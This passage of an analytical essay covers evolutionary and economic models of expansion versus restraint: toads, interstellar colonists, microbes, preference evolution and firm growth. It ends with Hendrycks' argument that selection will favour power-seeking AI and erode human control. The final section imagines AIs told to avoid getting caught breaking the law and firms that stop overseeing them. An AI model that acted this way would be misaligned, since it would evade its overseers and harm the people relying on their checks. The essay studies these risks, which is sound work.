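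All cane toads can travel fast when conditions suit them, but those at the tropical front do so almost whenever they can. The change seems to have begun with toads not returning to the same shelter each day, and they started to move further each night only later.

Fast toads may become common at an expanding frontier even if they leave no more offspring than slow ones. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call this spatial sorting. Only the fastest movers reach the edge, so they breed with each other, and some of their offspring are faster still. In a computer model, the researchers gave fast and slow animals the same expected number of offspring. Genes for fast movement had become common at the front after 100 generations of expansion, while the genes for movement showed no consistent change after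 500 generations in a stable habitat.

Shine and colleagues prefer not to call this natural selection, because it doesn't require differences in survival or reproduction. Both processes probably operate in the wild, since toads at a thinly populated front also have less competition for food. Still, the fastest toads suffer more spinal injuries and die at higher rates, so their success at the front does not mean that speed is good for them.

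Something similar could happen to warehouse AIs. If a new region opens and the systems that build fastest get there first, most of the warehouses there will belong to fast builders. Slow builders might still be doing well in the older regions, but an observer who looked only at the new one would conclude that they had died out.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models an extreme case of frontier selection, interstellar colonization. Colonists launch "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, where each seed grows into a colony that launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on their values, and that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. He also assumes that the process has run long enough for selection to determine behaviour at the frontier.

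In slightly simplified form, the number of surviving seeds that one colony sends to the next generation is

G = R/(C × A),

where R is the resources the colony has gathered, C is the cost of launching a seed, and A is the number of launches needed for one to survive the trip. If x is the distance between generations of colonies and T is the time between them, the lineage advances at a speed of x/T. Colonists can raise this speed by leaving sooner, flying faster or flying further, but each of these lowers G.

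Suppose a colony can launch a million seeds, of which a thousand survive, so its lineage multiplies at the front. A rival lineage could send its seeds so early, or so far, that only one survives. It would still replace itself, and it would be ahead of the first lineage. Selection therefore keeps favoring speed over growth in numbers until the leading edge moves at the highest speed that keeps G at 1. At that point, an average of one seed from each oasis survives to colonize another.

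Selection at this front acts on behaviour, so colonists who want only speed would do well, but so would any others who acted the same way. It produces agents that act as if they had locust-like values. Selection also doesn't favour using up every resource. In Hanson's model, very few colonists stay far behind the front, and those few hurry to catch up, so large regions could remain quiet and full of unused resources.

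Hanson was responding partly to astronomers who expected selection to favor restraint. In a 1983 passage that he quotes, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves once they have apocalyptic weapons, so the ones that live long enough to colonize the galaxy are the least likely to be imperialists. In Hawk–Dove terms, they thought C was enormous. But they also recognized that restraint would have to extend to every state and individual in a surviving civilization. That condition is hard to meet, because in Hanson's model a single fast-moving lineage could eventually take over the front.

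The number of generations also affects which strategies selection favors. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection has many generations in which to act. If colonists instead crossed very long distances in a few jumps, internal competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. His colonists race partly because he assumes that no authority can enforce claims to empty oases.

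### Crowded habitats

When agents live close together and share food, fast growth can use up what they all depend on. Yeast can get energy from sugar by respiration or fermentation. According to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*, respiration yields 32 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per molecule of glucose, and fermentation yields only 2. Yet yeast with plenty of glucose ferments much of it, because fermentation lets a cell consume sugar faster.

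Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, used simulations and biochemical observations to study when selection favors efficient or wasteful use of food. In one version of their model, a unit of food produces 10 cells of an efficient strain or 1 cell of a wasteful one, and they add a few wasteful cells after the efficient strain has had time to establish itself. The wasteful strain can gain the advantage when the strains share the food, but efficiency may evolve when the environment has spatial structure.

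Suppose an efficient cell uses 0.1 units of sugar an hour to make one new cell, while a wasteful cell uses 2 units an hour to make two. Each drop of water contains 1,000 units of sugar. If one cell of each type starts in the same drop, the wasteful type eats at least 20/21 of the sugar and produces at least 952 new cells, while the efficient type produces at most 476. If each type has a drop to itself, the efficient type produces 10,000 new cells and the wasteful type 1,000. If someone then mixes these two populations and seeds new drops from the mixture, about 91% of the cells used will be efficient.

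In the shared drop, most of the sugar an efficient cell saves goes to its competitors, while in separate drops it goes to the cell's own descendants. Restraint therefore spreads when the agents that hold back, or copies of them, get enough of the benefit.

Also in 2006, Benjamin Kerr, Claudia Neuhauser and colleagues tested this idea with living organisms. They spread the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that infects and kills it, over a large network of small populations. Either could die out in one population and arrive again from another. They migrated only between nearby populations in one treatment, but could migrate anywhere in the network in the other. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when both competed for the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive on their own.

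Prudent viruses dominated when migration was local, and rapacious viruses evolved when it was unrestricted. This is better evidence than the toads provide, because the experimenters changed the migration pattern themselves. Restraint was also easy to lose, since mutations in a single gene, rI, are enough to make T4 more virulent.

*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review, reports broad agreement among theorists that restricted movement favours less harmful parasites. A highly virulent parasite quickly uses up the hosts around it. If it can spread only locally, it soon has no hosts left to infect, whereas a milder parasite still has healthy hosts nearby. Unrestricted movement keeps bringing virulent parasites to new hosts before the loss of local ones limits their spread.

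One exception appears in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* (Leggett, Wild and colleagues, 2017), which used a different virus and bacterium. The experiment had 24 virus populations, each divided among 12 wells, with strains that took about 29 or 37 minutes to kill a cell. Half the populations were transferred to fresh wells every 8 hours and half every 24 hours, and the longer interval left the viruses shorter of hosts. Some wells received one strain and others two competing strains.

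Scarcity of hosts favoured viruses that killed faster. After about 20 viral generations, the populations that were short of hosts killed their hosts in about 28 minutes, whether or not strains had competed within a well. Killing took about 31 minutes where hosts were more plentiful and each well had only one strain.

Leggett and colleagues attribute this to their fast killers being worse at spreading to new hosts. A virus can use up its hosts more slowly by killing each one slowly or by infecting fewer of them, and only the second was easily available here. The experiment started with strains in which fast killing and poor transmission already went together, so the result might have been different if the viruses had been free to evolve new combinations of these traits. It still shows that an agent can look aggressive in one respect and be restrained in another. For example, a warehouse AI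 might bargain very hard over each site but rarely look for new ones.

### Frequency dependence, diversity and cooperation

Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. In the replicator equation, the fitness fᵢ then changes as the types' shares of the population change. Hawks lose their advantage as they become common, because they meet each other more often, so the population can keep both hawks and doves.

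Some populations have no best type. In *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors*, Kerr, Riley and colleagues studied three strains of bacteria: one that makes a toxin, one that is sensitive to it and one that is resistant. The toxic strain kills the sensitive one. The resistant strain outgrows the toxic one because making toxin slows growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance interferes with functions such as taking in nutrients. When the bacteria interacted and spread only locally, all three strains survived in patches that moved across the surface as each strain displaced the one it could beat. When the researchers mixed the bacteria thoroughly, only the resistant strain remained.

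A community like this can even favour slower growth. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011) treat restraint as a form of altruism, because restrained individuals give up resources that others can take. But a strain that wipes out its victim too quickly removes the only check on its own enemy. If dispersal is local, the strain's own descendants then suffer from that enemy.

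In a December 2025 talk, Millidge used frequency dependence to dispute the idea that unrestrained competition would reduce AI systems to identical maximizers of power and reproduction. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no "uber-plankton" has replaced the rest. When one species does very well, others gain by specializing against it, which Millidge compares to people forming a coalition against someone who is taking over. Organisms also have limited energy, so none can be best at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others.

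This is good evidence that competition can preserve variety, but not that it rewards restraint. Every species of plankton still multiplies when conditions allow. Frequency dependence can also favor whatever is already common. If an AI with more warehouses gets cheaper trucks, it grows faster as its market share rises, and an early lead may leave it with the whole market.

Millidge argues that competition itself favours cooperation and the punishment of cheats, because a group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone. Millidge uses this to explain human kindness, anger at cheats and norms such as "thou shalt not steal", and thinks similar values could evolve among AIs, but only under certain conditions.

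Power has to be roughly equal, though not exactly, or the strongest agent can ignore the others. An agent with 30% of all resources is stronger than any of ten others with 7% each, but together they have more than twice as much as it does. Millidge expects coalition politics to matter when one agent is stronger than any other but weaker than all the others combined.

For selection to reward restraint, the agents must also have something to gain from each other, meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Suppose two warehouse AIs earn 3 each in every round that both honour a trucking agreement. An AI that breaks it earns 5 in that round, but from then on neither cooperates and each earns 1 a round. If each round is followed by another with probability w, the expected total is 3/(1 − w) from keeping the agreement and 5 + w/(1 − w) from breaking it. Keeping it earns at least as much as breaking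 it when w is at least 1/2. An AI that expects to leave the region next week has no such reason to keep it.

Millidge's other conditions are that agents can communicate well enough to coordinate, can detect and punish defection, and have limited computing power. People follow general rules against theft partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. An AI that could do so might cooperate for as long as that benefited it, without having anything we would recognise as a value.

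AIs may meet some of these conditions better than humans do. They could have longer memories, share information more directly and inspect each other's code. But Millidge also lists ways they could fail. Their power could become very unequal, and an AI that wants only paperclips may have little to trade with one that wants only staplers. AIs might also merge instead of cooperating as separate agents.

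Even if all the conditions hold, cooperation inside a group may help the group expand. Millidge's own example is liberal societies, which outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and several of them also built large empires. A coalition of warehouse AIs could keep peace among its members and use the money it saved to buy out everyone else.

### Preferences that others can see

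Selection can also act on what agents want. In work that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari began in the early 1990s, agents choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, while their material payoffs determine how fast their type spreads. When others see what an agent wants and respond to it, selection does not always favour agents that care only about material payoff.

Suppose two warehouse AIs each decide how many loads to handle. The price per load is 12 minus the total number of loads, and handling them costs nothing. If both AIs care only about profit, each handles 4 loads at a price of 4 and earns 16.

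Now suppose one AI values size for its own sake and counts each load as worth 3 more than the load earns. If the rival knows this, it expects the AI to expand and cuts back to 3 loads. The AI handles 6, the price falls to 3, and the AI earns 18 while its rival earns 9. An owner who kept the most profitable systems would therefore keep the one that values size as well as profit. If the rival doesn't know about the preference, it stays at 4 loads. The AI then handles 5.5 at a price of 2.5 and earns only 13.75, so selection works against the preference.

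A distaste for size can also raise an AI's profit. Suppose two AIs compete for 24 customers by setting prices. At equal prices they get 12 customers each, and each unit of difference in price moves one customer to the cheaper AI. Two profit-maximizing AIs would both charge 12 and earn 144. An AI with a distaste for size treats each customer as costing it 9 more than it really does, so it charges more. If the rival knows this, it raises its own price to 15. The AI then charges 18, serves only 9 customers and earns 162. The rival earns 225, but the AI still earns more than the 144 a pure profit-maximizer would have earned against the same rival. Again, the benefit depends on the rival knowing about the distaste. If the rival kept its price at 12, the AI would earn only about 124.

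Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that such cases are normal. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every family of distorted preferences, some amount of distortion benefits the agent and survives selection. A small distortion directly reduces profit very little, because profit barely changes near the best action, but the rival's reaction can have a larger effect. In the example with loads, a taste for size of 0.3 would lower the AI's profit by about 0.02 if its rival did not react. With the reaction, the AI's profit rises by about 0.38.

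Depending on the game, the distortion that survives under the theorem could be a taste for expansion or a distaste for it, and it could be altruism or spite. The main proof assumes that agents see each other's preferences perfectly, but Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which the result also holds when agents see those preferences imprecisely.

A taste that helps one agent may hurt everyone when it spreads. If selection can change only how strong the load-handling AIs' taste for size is, that taste settles at a value of 2.4 per load. Each AI then earns about 11.5 instead of 16, much as hawks leave a population poorer than doves would.

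In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reach a more hopeful result by allowing a much wider range of preferences. When agents can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient, which in the paper's symmetric games roughly means that agents do as well as they could by all playing the same way. If they did worse, a new type could gain ground by treating the established agents as they treat each other while cooperating with its own kind. In the Hawk–Dove example, this would move the average from the mixed population's 12 towards the doves' 20. When agents cannot see each other's preferences, stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action, and these can be much worse for everyone.

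Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much each signal reveals. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can upset an otherwise stable outcome if it fully reveals an opponent's preferences. Pardo's *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017) shows that frequent signals don't have this effect if each is almost uninformative. A warehouse AI that occasionally saw its rival's real goals could therefore affect selection more than one that constantly received vague assurances.

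If AIs could read each other's code as easily as Millidge suggests, they might satisfy the observability condition better than any animal or firm. But these models measure efficiency only by the players' payoffs. In the pricing example, selection settles on a distaste for size of 12 per customer. Both AIs then charge 24 and earn twice as much as before, while the customers, who are not players in the game, pay double. A reader commenting on Millidge's talk raises a similar objection, that trust and affection among machines need not extend to humans.

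## Whether firms grow because managers want it or because markets require it

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether firms grow because their managers like running big firms or because competition eliminates firms that stay small. Researchers can check some of these claims against company accounts, pay contracts and survey answers.

### Managers who want a bigger firm

The managers of large companies usually don't own them. The economist William Baumol proposed in 1958 that such managers seek the highest sales revenue they can get while keeping profit high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a trucking firm has no competitors. The price per load is $21 minus $1 for every thousand loads it carries, and each load costs the firm $6. Profit is highest at 7,500 loads, where it reaches $56,250. If the shareholders will accept any profit of at least $50,000, Baumol's manager carries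 10,000 loads instead, because revenue rises from $101,250 to $110,000.

Baumol's manager chooses a larger size and then stays there. Robin Marris dealt with continuing growth in *The Economic Theory of "Managerial" Capitalism* (1964). He thought managers gain pay, power and standing as their firm grows, but risk their jobs if it grows too fast. Fast growth pushes a firm into less promising markets and uses profits it could have paid to shareholders. The share price falls, and at some point an outsider can buy the company cheaply and dismiss the managers.

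A simplified version shows the trade. If a firm earns a return p on its assets, pays for growth at rate g out of its profits, and has shareholders who could earn i elsewhere, each dollar of its assets has a market value of

(p − g)/(i − g).

Suppose i is 10%, and the return on assets falls from 15% as the firm grows faster.

| Growth per year | Return on assets | Market value per dollar of assets |
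|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | 1.50 |
| 3% | 14.1% | 1.59 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 1.50 |
| 6% | 11.4% | 1.35 |
| 7% | 10.1% | 1.03 |

Shareholders do best when the firm grows at about 3%. If takeover becomes a threat once the firm's value drops below 1.35, managers who want growth will choose 6%. The extra growth comes from the managers' goal, while rivalry over control of the firm limits expansion here through the threat of takeover.

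Michael Jensen made a related argument in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Free cash flow is the money a firm has left after paying for every project that is worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this money paid out to them, but managers control more if they keep it and spend it. Jensen's main example is the oil industry, which had huge amounts of cash after the price rises of the 1970s and spent much of it on exploration that earned less than the cost of capital. Some oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about, as Mobil did when it acquired the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. Jensen recommended debt because a firm that owes interest has to pay the money out.

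Jensen expected managers to overexpand mostly in firms with large profits and few good investments, where product-market competition does little to discipline them. That fits Satz and Ferejohn's view that an agent's own aims matter more when its environment leaves it room to choose.

### Spare capacity as a cause of growth

Edith Penrose gave a different account in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A firm buys resources in whole units, so it nearly always has some it isn't fully using. If one machine sorts 300 parcels an hour and another labels 200, a warehouse uses both fully only when it handles a multiple of 600 parcels an hour. Managers are the most important case. Planning a new depot takes up much of their time, but once it runs smoothly they have time to spare and know more. Using that time costs the firm little, so the firm looks for new work for them.

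The same managers limit how fast the firm can grow. Newcomers have to work alongside experienced colleagues before they can manage, and a firm can't hire outsiders who already have that experience. If five experienced managers together can train one newcomer a year, the management team can't grow by more than 20% a year. At that rate, a firm would need about 25 years to go from one warehouse to a hundred. Penrose's limit applies only to the rate of growth; she saw no reason for firms to stop growing at some best size.

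This explanation requires a manager who wants to use spare resources, but the manager need not value size for itself. A profit-seeking owner would fill the idle hours too. Spare capacity can therefore turn an ordinary goal into an expansionary one, as easily obtained resources did for the lone agents discussed earlier. In *Edith Penrose* (2024), Langlois observes that Penrose inspired several research programmes in management theory but remained virtually unknown in economics.

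### Markets as a filter

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) proposed explaining firms' behaviour without assuming that they maximize profit or can foresee what will work. In his account, the economic system selects among whatever firms happen to try. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the surviving travellers will be, even though none of them planned their route.

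Milton Friedman used market selection in 1953 to defend the usual assumption that firms maximize profit. He wrote that a firm whose behaviour happens to match profit maximization "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while a firm whose behaviour does not will tend to lose resources. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) quotes this passage and notes that Alchian was more sceptical. Alchian thought firms needed only to do better than their rivals to survive, which may be far from the best possible.

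Penrose had already objected to this kind of reasoning in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Firms have nothing like genes, so it was unclear how a successful firm's character would pass to later ones. Penrose also argued that markets become crowded because people start businesses to make profits, since firms, unlike animals, have no inborn tendency to multiply. Alchian had hoped to leave motives out, but Penrose argued that they were needed to explain why there was any struggle for survival. She added that firms deliberately try to change their environment, for instance by creating demand for a new product.

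The objection about motives is strong. If every owner of a trucking firm were content with one truck and nobody else wished to enter the business, no competitor would arrive to drive out a firm with low profits. The objection about heredity is weaker, because Lewontin requires resemblance, and genes are only one source of it. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described another source in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms act on routines, which are settled ways of setting prices, making goods or deciding how much to invest. A firm with profitable routines grows by reinvesting its earnings, so its routines come to govern more of the industry. A firm searches for better routines when its old ones perform poorly.

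A firm can spread its routines by growing, without creating new firms, which avoids part of Yudkowsky's complaint that companies copy badly. But the argument depends on firms reinvesting what they earn. Suppose one firm earns 20% a year on its assets and reinvests a quarter of that, while another earns 8% and reinvests everything. The first grows by 5% a year and the second by 8%, so after 30 years the first is 4.3 times its original size and the second, though less profitable, is 10 times. Friedman's conclusion can still hold if outside investors move enough money into the more profitable firm.

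### Why the best earners may not be the survivors

Dutta and Radner showed that maximizing profit can even cause a firm to fail. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, and the firm fails if its capital runs out. They define profit as the discounted value of what the firm pays out, since investors gain nothing from money it never pays out. Keeping a reserve protects the firm against a run of losses but delays payouts to its owners. With diminishing returns to capital, the profit-maximizing policy is to pay out nothing until the reserve reaches a certain level and then to pay out everything above it. The reserve never grows past that level, so a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it.

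Suppose a firm has average earnings of 1 million a year with a standard deviation of 3 million, and the interest rate is 5%. In the simplest version of the model, where retained money stays in the reserve, the profit-maximizing ceiling is about 12 million. The table compares three policies for a firm that starts with a reserve of that size.

| What the firm pays out | Chance that it never fails | Present value of payouts |
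|---|---|---|
| Everything above 12 million | 0% | 20 million |
| A fixed 0.75 million a year | 49% | 12.1 million |
| Nothing | 93% | 0 |

The profit-maximizing firm lasts about 48 years on average. The firm with fixed payments may last forever because it holds a larger reserve than its shareholders want, and if it does last, that reserve keeps growing.

Investors would prefer the first policy, and nobody would fund a firm that never pays out. But the firm with fixed payments returns slightly more than the 12 million invested in it, so it can raise money if the better firms can't absorb all the available capital. Dutta and Radner prove that when firms differ enough in productivity, some that don't maximize profit will get funding and have a chance of surviving forever. If a similar group of new firms arrives each year, the share of profit-maximizers among all surviving firms eventually approaches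 zero.

The result holds only eventually, and in 48 years an industry's technology and customers may change completely. The model also leaves out takeovers, which could remove the managers of a firm that hoards cash. And the result concerns the number of firms of each kind, which may not reflect how wealth is divided among them. Dutta and Radner mention a related model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms devoted to survival come to outnumber profit-maximizers, but the few remaining profit-maximizers hold most of the money. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, by contrast, find that market selection does favour profit-maximizing firms, but that the long-run behaviour of their evolving markets doesn't match the standard theory in which every firm maximizes profit. Friedman's conclusion therefore depends on how firms fail and who funds them.

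A firm can also get ahead of a rival by reducing the rival's profit more than its own. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms with market power, whose actions affect one another's profits. Suppose a second trucking firm with the same costs joins the market described earlier, so the price is now 21 minus the total number of loads. If each firm carries 5 loads, the price is 11 and each earns 25. Neither could earn more by changing its own number of loads. If one firm expands to 7 loads, the price falls to 9. The expanding firm then earns 21, which is 4 less than before, while its rival earns 15, which is 10 less.

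Whether expanding helps the firm survive depends on how firms are selected. If any firm that earns less than 20 has to close, the expanding firm survives and its rival doesn't. If the threshold is 24, both close, although both would have survived if each had carried 5 loads. If lenders instead always close whichever firm earns less and replace it with a copy of the other, selection favours larger firms as long as the price is above cost, because both firms earn the same margin on each load. This continues until the two firms carry 15 loads between them and the price falls to 6, which leaves neither with any profit.

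### Owners who install a taste for sales

Unlike Schaffer's case, strategic delegation depends on how the rival reacts. John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) showed that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more with a manager who cares about something else.

Suppose the owner of one trucking firm pays her manager half for profit and half for revenue. The manager counts only half the cost of each load, so he acts as if a load cost 3 instead of 6. The rival's manager knows about this contract, expects more loads on the market, and cuts back.

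| How the owners pay their managers | Loads carried | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for profit alone | 5 and 5 | 11 | 25 and 25 |
| One half for revenue, the other for profit alone | 7 and 4 | 10 | 28 and 16 |
| Both half for revenue | 6 and 6 | 9 | 18 and 18 |

The owner gains 3 by hiring a manager who wants sales. If her rival has already done so, she gains 2 by following, earning 18 instead of 16. Both owners therefore end up with managers who want to expand, and both earn less than before.

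Fershtman and Judd let owners choose any mix of profit and revenue. When price equals a minus the total number of loads and both firms have a cost of c per load, each owner in equilibrium puts a weight on profit of

1 − (a − c)/(5c).

With a at 21 and c at 6, the weight on revenue is one half, as in the table. The weight shrinks when there are many firms, because each has little influence on the others. With the same demand and costs, it would be about 22% with ten firms and 2.5% with a hundred. A monopolist would put no weight on revenue. The pressure to give managers expansionary goals is therefore strongest when there are a few large rivals.

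If firms sell somewhat different services and compete on price, however, Fershtman and Judd find that owners should discourage sales, much as a distaste for size raised profits in the earlier pricing example. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same pair of results. Heifetz and colleagues' theorem about preferences has the same logic, except that the taste for size comes from selection rather than from an owner's deliberate choice.

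For the contract to work, it has to be visible and hard to change. Once the rival has cut back to 4 loads, the first owner could earn 30.25 instead of 28 by secretly telling her manager to maximize profit. A rival who suspects this has no reason to cut back. Uncertainty about demand also matters, because if owners knew exactly what demand would be, they could order their managers to carry a fixed number of loads, and a manager under such orders would ignore the rival's contract. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners want managers who can respond to conditions the owners can't foresee, and such managers will also respond to each other.

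The manager's desire for sales can outlast the competition that produced it, as a goal produced by selection can. If the second trucking firm closes and the first owner doesn't change her manager's contract, he carries 9 loads, although she would earn more if he carried 7.5. She can remove his goal by rewriting the contract, but a goal in a trained AI system might be much harder to remove.

Evidence that owners do this is mixed. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin compared the theory's predictions with data on pay and failed to confirm them. Most firms rewarded managers for raising profit, and the effect of sales on pay varied widely. Evidence from a change in disclosure rules is more favourable. When regulators forced public companies to publish details of executive pay, large firms that compete on quantity began to use more revenue-based pay, while smaller firms and firms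 that compete on price did not. The theory predicts this, since a contract can influence rivals only if they know about it. The result suggests that some firms use pay this way, but not that it accounts for much of their growth.

### What growth records show

If markets work as Friedman and Nelson and Winter described, more profitable firms should grow faster. The economist Alex Coad tested this in *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (2007) by following 9,721 French manufacturing firms from 1996 to 2002. Past profits had a positive effect on the growth of sales and employment but a negative effect on the growth of value added, which is the value of a firm's output minus what it buys from other firms. Growth had a strong positive effect on profits. In these firms, the advantages of growing seem to have outweighed any strain on management, although Penrose's limit suggests that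 fast growth would cause such strain and lower profit.

*Exploring the processes of firm growth* (Coad, 2010) found that French manufacturing firms tended to grow first in employment, then in sales, then in profits. A rise in profits was generally followed by little growth in employment or sales, so firms whose profits rose mostly did not use the money to grow.

These results weaken the claim that markets steadily transfer resources to the firms that earn most. They don't show that managers' wishes drive growth, because a firm may hire ahead of sales it has good reason to expect. In the survey *Firm Growth* (2007), Coad also warns that growth has a large random element and that attempts to explain it have had limited success. Luck can make a few firms very large even if managers at every firm want the same thing.

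Productivity gives another way to measure selection. Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, reports that productivity differences between firms in the same industry are wide and long-lasting. The differences should shrink if only the best firms survived. When economists break down an industry's productivity growth, they attribute most of it to firms that improve and only a small remainder, the selection term in the Price equation, to better firms gaining ground on worse ones. Selection could still act more strongly on willingness to reinvest than on productivity.

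### How firms that stay small survive

Many owners don't want their firms to grow. In *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, Hurst and Pugsley (2011) used a survey of 1,214 Americans who were starting a business. About three-quarters wanted a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees, and 24% wanted the business to be as large as possible. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years. Founders could give up to two reasons for starting a business. Half gave a reason such as being their own boss or setting their own hours, while 34% mentioned income.

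Hurst and Pugsley also found that most small firms that survive hardly grow, so most of these founders got what they wanted. Founders' motives predicted some of the difference in growth. Those who started a business to pursue a new product or a good idea were more likely to want growth and to achieve it. Stated goals are imperfect evidence, because a plumber who knows that plumbing firms usually stay small may adjust her hopes accordingly. But she gave her answer before market conditions could limit her business's growth.

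The survey also allows a rough test of selection. The researchers found 162 businesses that still had revenue four years later. Among their founders, 28% had wanted the largest possible firm at the start, compared with 24% of everyone in the original survey. With so few survivors, that gap could easily be chance. If it were real, growth-minded founders would have been about 1.2 times as likely as the others to still be in business. Even at that rate, and with no new founders, they would take about 22 years to become the majority of owners. But new founders arrive all the time, and most want to stay small.

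Small firms survive partly because size brings little advantage in many trades. Two-thirds of American firms with fewer than 20 employees are in just 40 of 294 industries, including plumbing, law, dentistry and restaurants, which mostly serve local customers. A law firm takes few clients from another law firm two hundred miles away. Fontanelli describes models in which customers like variety and buy something from every firm, so a bigger competitor can gain sales without taking all of a smaller one's business.

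An owner's other goals can also help the firm compete. Suppose a plumber could earn $60,000 a year working for a large chain, but being her own boss is worth $15,000 a year to her. She will keep her business open as long as it earns her more than $45,000. The chain has to pay its plumbers $60,000, so it can undercut her only if its size saves it more than $15,000 per plumber. She has no interest in growing the business, but she will accept less money to keep it, which makes her hard to drive out. Nobody can replace her as manager either, because she owns the firm.

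This protection is limited in retailing, which includes both small local shops and very large chain stores. From 2003 to 2005, retail's rate of job creation was almost 10 percentage points above that of other sectors, and Hurst and Pugsley attribute nearly all of this to a small number of firms. Small shopkeepers compete for customers with rivals whose size helps them buy cheaply.

Whether restraint is common also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. In 2007, about 90% of American firms with paid employees had fewer than 20, but these firms employed only about 20% of the workforce. A founder who only wants to run a small business can accept that low share as long as large firms don't displace her.

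### When copying is cheap

Small firms are protected partly because a good firm is hard to reproduce. A successful restaurant can't open a thousand branches next week, because it would have to find and train a thousand managers. An AI system that runs a warehouse well could start work in a second warehouse with everything it has learned. Penrose's limit on growth would then largely disappear, and the pace of growth would depend on how quickly the system's owner could get buildings, trucks and computing power.

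Copying would also largely overcome the weak heredity that Yudkowsky saw in companies, because a copied AI keeps the original's habits, including the share of its earnings it reinvests.

Easy copying strengthens selection for whatever investors reward, which may be growth in one industry and thrift in another. Dutta and Radner say that Friedman's argument holds in their model if anyone can replicate the most productive firm instantly and without limit. No investor would then fund a firm that paid less than the best, so firms that pile up reserves for their own safety would get no money. By the same reasoning, a warehouse AI that bought depots just to grow would lose its investors to a copy of an AI that bought only profitable ones. Even a short delay in copying allows other behaviour, and real AI systems would still differ in their data, licences and access to hardware.

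An AI that runs firms could also spread without any of those firms growing. Suppose a hundred plumbers each want to stay small, and all of them hire a copy of the same AI to set prices and schedule jobs. The firms stay the same size and their owners are content, but the AI has gone from one copy to a hundred and now influences how the whole local trade operates. If its developer later raised the share of earnings it recommends reinvesting, all hundred firms could start to grow at the same time, even though their owners still wanted small businesses.

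## The argument that natural selection will favour expansionist AI

The pricing AI in the last example spread through a hundred plumbing firms because plumbers chose it, whether or not spreading was one of its goals. Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that choices like these will shape AI across the whole economy, and that people may lose control as a result.

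The argument has three steps, and critics have disputed each of them. First, AI systems will differ, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so natural selection will act on them. Second, competition will make this selection strong compared with people's efforts to steer AI. Third, selection usually produces selfish behaviour, which in AI systems would include seeking power.

### Whether AI systems evolve

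Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential propagation. He expects variation because an army, a company and a household want different things from an AI. He expects heredity because even a developer that trains a new model from scratch reuses the architecture, data and training methods that worked last time. Competitors also imitate successful products. After Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

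Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet these conditions but point out that the conditions are minimal. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's later idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian population, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them in small, unplanned ways. AI developers, by contrast, take ideas from many earlier systems at once, redesign large parts in a single step, and make changes because they expect them to work.

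These differences make biological evolution a poor model for AI, but traits can still spread among AI systems. If a warehouse AI doubles its owner's sites by reinvesting everything it earns, a rival developer can set its own AI to do the same a week later. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes deliberate design as a reason to expect faster evolution, since AI systems could improve without waiting for lucky mutations and could pass on what they had learned.

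### How strong selection is compared with human control

Hendrycks treats it as settled that selection will act on AI systems, but not how strongly. He expects strong selection if AI systems change quickly, there are many different ones, and companies or countries compete fiercely. In one of his stories, most companies tell their AIs not to break the law, while a few tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so it tends to do better. Companies also stop checking their AIs' work after months without a mistake, because checking is expensive.

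In another of his examples, a government at war might accept a 10% chance of losing control of its autonomous weapons if it were certain to lose the war without them. That government is responding strategically to an enemy, and an arms agreement that both sides could verify would remove its reason to take the risk. Some of the pressure that Hendrycks attributes to evolution therefore comes from what people expect their rivals to do.

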